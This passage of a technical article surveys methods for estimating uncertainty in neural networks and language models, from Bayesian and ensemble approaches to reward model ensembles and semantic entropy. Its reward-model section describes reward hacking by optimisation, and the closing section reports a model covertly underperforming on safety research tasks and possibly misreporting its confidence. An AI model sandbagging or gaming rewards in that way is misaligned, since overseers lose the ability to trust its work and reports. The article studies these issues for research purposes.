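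The variational row in the table represents the family of methods that includes Bayes by Backprop. On MNIST, it had the worst accuracy on ordinary digits but beat every other method by a wide margin when the digits were heavily rotated or shifted. For CIFAR-10, the researchers had to put distributions on only some of the layers, remove a standard component of the network and tune the starting values carefully. They could not get the method to work well on ImageNet or on the type of network they used for text, and it performed so badly on the adverts that they left it out of the main plots. They conclude that rankings on MNIST are a poor guide to rankings on other datasets. This is a problem for Bayes by Backprop, since MNIST was its main test in 2015.

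The most worrying result comes from a test on bacterial DNA. Networks trained to distinguish ten classes of bacteria were given a mixture of those classes and sixty unknown ones. Ensembles again did best, but even among their answers with at least 90% confidence, fewer than 65% were right.

### Whether better Bayesian inference would help

One explanation is that these methods are poor approximations, and that the exact posterior would be uncertain in the right places. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, give this explanation some support. They studied what happens between two clusters of data, using the independent bell curves that Bayes by Backprop normally uses. For a network with one hidden layer, they proved that on certain lines between two points $p$ and $q$, such as a line through the origin, the variance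 at any point $r$ closer to the origin than both satisfies

$$\mathbb{V}[f(r)] \leq \mathbb{V}[f(p)] + \mathbb{V}[f(q)]$$

If the standard deviation is 0.1 at each cluster, it can't exceed about 0.14 at such a point between them, however wide the gap. The 2015 curve is consistent with this, because the theorem does not limit the width of the bands beyond the data.

The cause is the independence of the weights. If we hold the first layer fixed, the variance of the output is

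$$\sum_i \mathbb{V}[w_i]\,\max(0, a_i(x))^2 + \mathbb{V}[b]$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the input to hidden unit $i$, $w_i$ is its output weight and $b$ is a constant added at the end. As $x$ moves along a line, each term is either flat or curves upwards, so the sum cannot have a hump in the middle. Correlated weights would add negative terms and make a hump possible. (The full proof also has to deal with uncertainty in the first layer.)

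This can make choosing training examples by uncertainty worse than choosing them at random. Foong and colleagues selected 50 examples from a naval dataset, always picking the one with the highest predicted variance. The one-layer variational network ended with an error of 0.94, close to what it would get by always predicting zero. Picking examples at random gave 0.15. With exact inference in an infinitely wide version of the network, choosing by uncertainty cut the error from 0.12 to 0.04.

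They also proved that networks with two hidden layers can represent the missing uncertainty, but training did not produce it. Deeper networks were often overconfident by a factor of ten between the clusters. Even when they started from a good solution, further training lost it. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports a more encouraging result for depth. After a search for the right balance between prior and data, a three-layer network showed substantial uncertainty between clusters, though still less than a near-exact method gave.

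Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tested the explanation in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* by getting as close to the exact posterior as they could. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that draws weights from the true posterior if it runs for long enough. On CIFAR-10, this took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data.

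They then measured how well confidence separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, using AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets lower confidence than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5. With photographs from other classes as the unfamiliar images, the near-exact posterior scored 0.857 and an ensemble of 50 networks scored 0.853. With house numbers, they scored 0.881 and 0.853. A specialised detector, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images, scored 0.882 and 0.991 on the two sets. Near-exact inference was therefore a little better than the ensemble on both sets, but much worse than the specialised detector on house numbers.

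On corrupted images, the near-exact Bayesian posterior did worse than every other method in the comparison. In a follow-up paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) report, for example, that on heavily pixelated photographs the near-exact posterior was right 44% of the time and an ordinary network 69%. On clean photographs, the posterior was more accurate than the ordinary network by more than five percentage points.

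Their explanation is easiest to see with MNIST, where the corner pixels are always black. A black pixel has the value zero, so the weights attached to it have no effect on any training prediction. The data give no information about those weights, so their posterior is the same as their prior. If noise lights up a corner pixel after training, the network multiplies its value by random weights. Ordinary training instead pulls such weights towards zero, so the network ignores the corner.

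### Why a posterior need not be uncertain far from the data

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, make the more basic objection that Bayes' rule alone does not make uncertainty rise with distance from the data. Suppose only two hypotheses are possible, and they give different answers for every input. Once the data rule out one of them, exact Bayesian inference leaves no epistemic uncertainty anywhere, even far from the data. Whether uncertainty rises with distance depends on which functions the prior allows.

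A Gaussian process shows how this works. It is a Bayesian model that puts a prior directly on functions, through a kernel $k(x,x')$ that sets how strongly the values at two inputs go together. A very wide neural network behaves like one. The remaining variance at a new input $x_*$ is

$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - \sum_i \beta_i(x_*)\,k(x_*,x_i)$$

that is, the prior variance minus what the training inputs $x_i$ reveal, where the weights $\beta_i$ depend on the data. With the popular RBF kernel, $k = \exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2l^2)$, the prior variance is 1 everywhere and the influence of a training point fades with distance. After one noise-free observation, the variance is zero at that point, 0.63 at a distance $l$ and almost 1 at a distance $3l$. This is the behaviour that the safety argument needs.

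Common neural networks correspond to other kernels. If a network is built from ReLU units, which output $\max(0,a)$, and has no constant terms, doubling its input doubles its output. An ensemble of such networks that all give the right answer at $x$ would therefore have zero disagreement at $1000x$, however strange that input is. Constant terms and more data complicate this, but D'Angelo and Henning found that the uncertainty of standard ReLU networks did not track the training data well, even with exact inference. In one of their tests on digits, the uncertainty was much higher for an ordinary test digit than for a picture of clothing.

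They also argue that this drawback is sometimes worth accepting. If a modeller knows that a pattern repeats and builds this into the prior, the model can be both certain and correct far outside the data. In their example, the repeating prior roughly halved the test error, from 0.029 to 0.014, but the model's uncertainty no longer indicated where the data were. This is better for a user who wants correct answers but worse for one who wants an alarm on every new kind of input.

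The main reply is to choose better priors or more varied ensemble members. Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that even loose Gaussian priors on the weights give useful priors on functions, and that deep ensembles approximate Bayesian averaging better than the standard methods do. The near-exact experiments support the second point, since the ensembles' predictions were closer to the near-exact posterior than those of variational inference. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training inputs never vary, and they report better accuracy under corruption. But this prior works by making the network ignore the lit corner, so it should also reduce disagreement about such images, which is bad if the corner is a warning sign rather than irrelevant.

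Other priors are designed to make uncertainty rise on unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning show that networks with cosine units behave much like the RBF kernel on simple problems. They warn that uncertainty probably tracks data density much less well for high-dimensional inputs such as images. Methods that impose a chosen prior on functions also need someone to specify the region of inputs where it should hold. For ensembles, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggested training the members to make less similar predictions. This would help where the members happen to share a tendency, but someone would still have to decide what they should disagree about.

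### Unfamiliar and uncertain are different questions

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) take the objection further in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that a classifier's uncertainty is about which of its labels fits an input, and that its training does not require it to learn whether the input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Andrew Gordon Wilson, who co-wrote both 2021 papers with Izmailov, is also an author of this critique, so it does not come from opponents of Bayesian methods.

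A network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks did so with 95% accuracy. When it was shown dogs, its internal features for them almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because nothing in its training required it to tell the two apart. A detector based on those features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Familiar inputs can also be mistaken for unfamiliar ones. Some ImageNet photographs contain several objects and so fit several labels, and models are rightly uncertain about them even though they are familiar. Confidence separated these photographs from unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

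Li and colleagues set the threshold for 14 image models so that 95% of familiar images would pass. On average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar images also passed. These models were single networks. An ensemble would probably do somewhat better, but it is unlikely to close a gap this large, given the small differences in the 2021 comparison.

Their argument against epistemic uncertainty in particular is weaker. They reason that with unlimited familiar data the posterior shrinks to a point, so epistemic uncertainty vanishes even though unfamiliar inputs remain. In their experiment, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the training set grew. But that experiment put a distribution only on the network's last layer, where familiar data can determine every weight. The black corners of MNIST images are a counterexample to the general claim, because no number of ordinary digits would narrow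 the distribution over the weights attached to those pixels. Whether more data removes the warning signal therefore depends on the model.

Larger models trained on broader data do better at detection, since they learn more features that might tell a dog from a cat. But even with the largest model they tested, which was trained on data from across the internet, Li and colleagues found errors that no detector could avoid. They also tried training a model to be uncertain about a collection of outside images. This improved detection on most of their tests of unknown classes, but it lowered accuracy on corrupted versions of familiar images by more than 10%.

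The most direct solution is to add a label for "something else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It then gave that label to bottles and cans, but not to hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Similarly, a website that identifies dog breeds and used cats as its examples of "not a dog" would probably label a lynx correctly, but might still label a fox as a breed of dog.

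## Whether the estimates hold for large language models

A large language model writes by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text (pretraining), then adjust it on a smaller set of examples for a particular job (fine-tuning).

A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes 140 GB of memory. Bayes by Backprop doubles that to 280 GB, and an ensemble of five networks needs 700 GB. Pretraining all five would also take five times the computation. Few developers will use that much memory and computation for an uncertainty estimate, so most research on language models treats only a small part of the network as uncertain.

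### Uncertain adapters

The small part is usually a LoRA adapter. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to fine-tune. It leaves each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added on:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, together they have 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. $B$ starts at zero, so fine-tuning begins from exactly the pretrained model.

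The simplest use of this is to train several adapters for one model and average their predictions. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) tested this in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, using a 13-billion-weight model that takes up 25 GB on disk. Each adapter takes up 30 MB, so five add 0.15 GB, whereas an ensemble of five full models would need an extra 100 GB. The ensembles usually improved both accuracy and calibration on multiple-choice questions, but they could still be badly overconfident. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, an ensemble was right 41% of the time with a calibration error of 0.40. When the researchers fine-tuned on some MMLU subjects and tested on others, low confidence identified questions from the new subjects no better than chance. They suspect this is because the models could answer many of those questions,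 so low confidence would have been a mistake.

*BLoB* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) builds directly on Bayes by Backprop. It gives every weight in $A$ a mean and a standard deviation, and leaves the weights in $B$ as single values. If $B$ were uncertain too, early draws would badly disrupt the pretrained model, and training would need an impractical number of draws to average out the noise.

BLoB also changes how the method stores the standard deviation. The 2015 formula, $\sigma = \log(1+\exp(\rho))$, has a slope of roughly $\sigma$ when $\sigma$ is small. BLoB uses $\sigma = G^2$, whose slope is $2\sqrt{\sigma}$. At $\sigma = 0.01$ the slopes are 0.01 and 0.2, so BLoB's standard deviations can grow much faster from their tiny starting values.

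The table gives results for the version of Llama 2, a language model, that has 7 billion weights. ARC-Challenge is a set of hard school science questions. For the last column, the researchers fine-tuned the model on elementary science and tested it on college physics. Laplace-LoRA, a competing method, fits a bell curve around an adapter's weights after training.

| Method | Accuracy, ARC-Challenge | Calibration error, ARC-Challenge | Calibration error, college physics |
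|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter | 69.1% | 0.290 | 0.296 |
| Bayes by Backprop on the adapter | 68.1% | 0.262 | 0.261 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 66.2% | 0.292 | 0.175 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 66.8% | 0.163 | 0.139 |
| BLoB, ten draws | 68.8% | 0.096 | 0.183 |

On familiar questions, BLoB cut the calibration error by two-thirds with almost no loss of accuracy. On college physics, it did no better than the ensemble and worse than Laplace-LoRA. All five methods answered only 29–32% of these four-option questions correctly, so a calibration error of 0.183 still means a lot of misplaced confidence. Wang and colleagues tested BLoB on classification and left open whether it works for generated text, which is what most people use language models for.

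Temperature scaling, a much simpler method than BLoB, often does as well on familiar questions. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared temperature scaling with BLoB and its successors on models of up to 14 billion weights. On a standard test of science questions, temperature scaling was competitive with BLoB at every size. The Bayesian methods did better when there were few training examples, but the advantage faded as the training set grew. They also take more computation to run, because each of the ten draws requires its own pass through the whole model. Their best result was in choosing which examples to label next, where ScalaBL, a successor to BLoB that puts a distribution on only eight numbers per adapter, did especially well.

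In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) test a newer variant that randomly switches off some of an adapter's eight or so components, and they report good calibration without a loss of accuracy. In another, *BaLoRA*, Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026) let the amount of noise depend on the input. On a materials science task, its uncertainty tracked the model's errors better than that of an ensemble of adapters. But on a sentence sentiment task, the ensemble method in *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) beat Laplace-LoRA on accuracy and Brier score and ran more than ten times faster, though Laplace-LoRA had a marginally lower calibration error.

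Adapters solve most of the memory problem and improve calibration when fine-tuning data are scarce, but they represent no uncertainty about the pretrained weights $W_0$. If the model learned something false during pretraining, such as an error about a drug's side effects, every adapter starts from that error, and all of them will probably repeat it unless the fine-tuning examples happen to contradict it.

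### Shared pretraining

Gleave and Irving (2022) ran into this problem in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, before adapters were common. They made several copies of one pretrained model, gave each a new random final layer, and fine-tuned each copy in full to predict which of two summaries people would prefer. The ensemble's overall confidence was well calibrated, but the disagreement among its members was much less useful. When they used disagreement to choose 4,096 comparisons for labelling, the resulting model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

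To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained an "oracle" model on all the human ratings and used its labels in place of the human ones, so they knew the true probability of each preference. They could then check whether the ensemble's members disagreed most where the ensemble was most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and reached at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than 13% of the variation in error. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model. They didn't test this by training an ensemble of separately pretrained models, and their largest model had only 1.3 billion weights.

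Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, have since measured how much diversity shared training removes. They trained small language models that share the first part of their training and then continue separately on the same data in different orders. If the shared part is a fraction $b/T$ of the whole, the share of disagreement lost, compared with fully independent models, is about

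$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

Models that separate halfway through training lose 63% of their disagreement, and models that separate with a tenth of training left lose 82%. Adapters disagree even less. In one comparison, models that separated five-eighths of the way through kept about 30% of the disagreement by this formula, and pairs of adapters from the same point had a quarter to half as much as those models. This is good evidence for Gleave and Irving's suspicion.

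Comparing models from different developers can reveal errors that one model repeats consistently. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares how similar a model's answers are to each other with how similar they are to other models' answers. If a model gives 1912 as the date of a treaty ten times out of ten, while models from other families mostly give 1915, the mismatch suggests that 1912 may be wrong. The method needs no new training, since the other models already exist. But different developers train on much of the same public text, so their models could share a popular misconception that the comparison would miss.

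### Shrinking disagreement

Disagreement between networks may also fade as they grow, even when they are trained separately. The argument in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) starts with averages. If single networks' predictions vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, averages over groups of 16 networks vary with a standard deviation of only 0.05. Disagreement between the groups therefore shrinks toward zero as the groups grow, although the networks inside each group disagree as much as before. Kirsch hypothesizes that a very wide network is like such a group, because its layers average over many internal units.

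In Kirsch's experiments on handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less while their accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch also cut ten subnetworks out of a single wide network, choosing them to be as different as possible, and recovered much of the disagreement of a real ensemble. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, as Kirsch acknowledges. The experiments used toy problems and image models. On the digits, detection of unfamiliar images even improved slightly with width, so less disagreement doesn't necessarily make detection worse. Detection depends on whether disagreement shrinks more on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones.

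A related objection is that disagreement among ensemble members measures the wrong thing. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared ensembles of image classifiers with larger single networks, such as ones four times as wide. The predictions matched closely, input by input, on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Abe and colleagues concluded that disagreement mostly reflects how much a prediction would change if the network were bigger.

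Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved a version of this for random-feature models, which resemble neural networks where only the last layer learns. (Cunningham and Pleiss also worked on the 2022 paper.) When such a model has more features than training examples and little regularisation, the average of infinitely many models equals a single infinitely wide one, $h_\infty$. The variance across the ensemble is then

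$$\mathbb{V}[h(x)] = \mathbb{E}\left[(h(x) - h_\infty(x))^2\right]$$

The variance is the expected squared distance from the infinitely wide model's answer, which may be wrong. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, the variance is proportional to that of a Gaussian process, so it has a Bayesian meaning. With ReLU features, the two variances can differ a lot. The theorem does not directly cover the pretraining of language models, because they are usually trained on more tokens than they have weights. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples is closer to what the theorem assumes.

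*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* points to another arbitrary influence, the scale $\alpha$ of the random starting weights. In directions that the data leave undetermined, a linear model's weights stay at their starting values, so the ensemble's variance depends on $\alpha$. If the prior has a scale of $\tau$, the ensemble gets the epistemic part wrong by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$. Halving $\alpha$ would cut the reported variance to a quarter without any new information.

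Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the best reply, though they concede that disagreement shrinks. They split a language model's avoidable error into a visible part, which averaging over an ensemble removes, and an invisible part, which remains because the members share it. As the number of weights $N$ grows, the visible part falls roughly as $N^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between 0.08 and 0.20. The invisible part fell faster in every family they fitted. So as models grow, an ensemble reveals less avoidable error in total, but a larger share of the avoidable error that remains.

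The visible share of the error grows slowly with model size. In one family of models, the exponents were 0.162 for the visible part and 0.240 for the invisible part. If the visible share started at 20%, it would reach about 23% in a model ten times larger and 30% in one 1,000 times larger. These figures also depend on an estimate of the unavoidable error, which nobody knows exactly. Penalizing similar predictions did not help much, because it increased disagreement mainly by making the individual models worse. At the same budget, most of the ensembles still predicted text less well than one larger model.

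Still, the result is encouraging for unfamiliar inputs, since disagreement was higher on specialised material such as chess games and chemical formulas than on ordinary web text. In the larger public models, disagreement also predicted a model's errors better than that model's own entropy did. Independent pretraining therefore seems to give a useful signal, but developers find it too expensive.

### Reward models under optimisation

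An ensemble of reward models has a harder task than an ensemble of classifiers, because another model is searching for outputs that score well. Suppose five reward models all give output A a score of 4, while output B gets 9, 9, 9, 9 and −6. A system that maximises the mean picks B, whose mean is 6, while one that maximises the minimum picks A. A compromise is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. B's variance is 36, so a multiple of 0.1 lowers its score to 2.4, below A's score of 4.

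Now suppose all five wrongly give output C a 9. C's mean and minimum scores are both 9 and the variance is zero, so all three rules choose C.

Such outputs may be rare, but optimisation can still find them. If one output in a thousand is like C, a system that picks the best of ten outputs will come across one about 1% of the time, rising to 63% if it picks the best of a thousand. This is the reward hacking that *Concrete Problems* suggested weight uncertainty might reduce.

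Early results were promising. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained ensembles of five smaller ones to imitate it. Too much optimisation against the smaller models can lower the score the large model gives. When the researchers picked the best of many outputs, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalising variance among its scores almost eliminated this decline. With reinforcement learning, where the language model trains on the scores, they also needed a small penalty for straying from the original model.

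Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*. They compared ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Separate pretraining worked better, as Gleave and Irving would have predicted. Both kinds of ensemble beat a single reward model, but neither stopped reward hacking. For example, the reward models all favoured answers formatted as lists, so the language model learned to write lists. The reward model that Coste and colleagues used in place of human judgement might have had the same bias, so their test could have missed errors of this kind.

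*RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares the common uncertainty methods for reward models and finds that the model's size and initialisation matter most. It suggests that most earlier work could have benefited from different design choices, so some of the weak results may be due more to the reward models than to ensembles. But it compares the methods on accuracy and calibration, and a reward model can do well on both while still giving C a 9.

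### Confidence without an ensemble

Many users of language models cannot train an ensemble or even see the weights, but they can sometimes see the probability of each token. In pretrained models, these probabilities are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, though further training can make them less so. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a calibration error of 0.007 on part of MMLU before the model's final training and 0.074 after it.

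The probability a model assigns to the exact words of a free-form answer is a poor guide to its confidence in that answer, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Another option is to ask the model how confident it is. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) that for models trained on human feedback, confidence stated in words was often better calibrated than the token probabilities. But stated confidence is also generated text, and training can change it without changing how often the answers are right.

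*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to avoid counting differences in wording as uncertainty. The method samples several answers to one question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups. For example, ten answers to a question about the capital of France might consist of "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "The capital is Paris" three times. The entropy over the wordings is 1.57 bits, but the semantic entropy is zero because all ten answers mean the same thing. If the answers named ten different cities, the semantic entropy would be 3.3 bits.

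Across a range of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.79, against 0.69 for ordinary entropy. It detects made-up answers that change each time the model is asked. But if the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, semantic entropy is zero and the error goes undetected.

Even a good uncertainty estimate is useless if the model answers when its uncertainty is high. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests reward this behavior. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores nothing, so a model trained to score well learns to guess.

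Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. An answer with a chance $p$ of being right then earns

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above $t$. At a threshold of 75%, a mistake loses three points. The mushroom task had the same ratio of loss to gain. The proposal makes abstention worthwhile, but the model still needs a reasonable estimate of $p$ to abstain on the right questions.

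Current models differ widely in how often they abstain. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often a model guesses instead of abstaining on the factual questions it fails to answer correctly. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

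These figures measure how models answer questions, not ensemble uncertainty. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, even if its uncertainty estimates were poor. The rate also leaves out how many questions a model answers correctly. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half the rest gives ten wrong answers, while one that answers 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on 11% of the rest gives about seven. The figures do show that large models can avoid frequent guessing.

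### Not knowing and not trying

These methods are all meant to detect errors that come from ignorance. A model can also do bad work on a task it can do well. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model had underperformed on some safety research tasks without disclosing it.

Uncertainty estimates are not designed to detect when a model withholds effort. Such a model may be confident of the right answer, and several copies with the same training may withhold effort in the same way, so their disagreement would stay low. Asking the model for its confidence doesn't help if it misreports that too. A developer needs evidence of what the model can do at full effort, such as its results on equally hard tasks with a different stated purpose.
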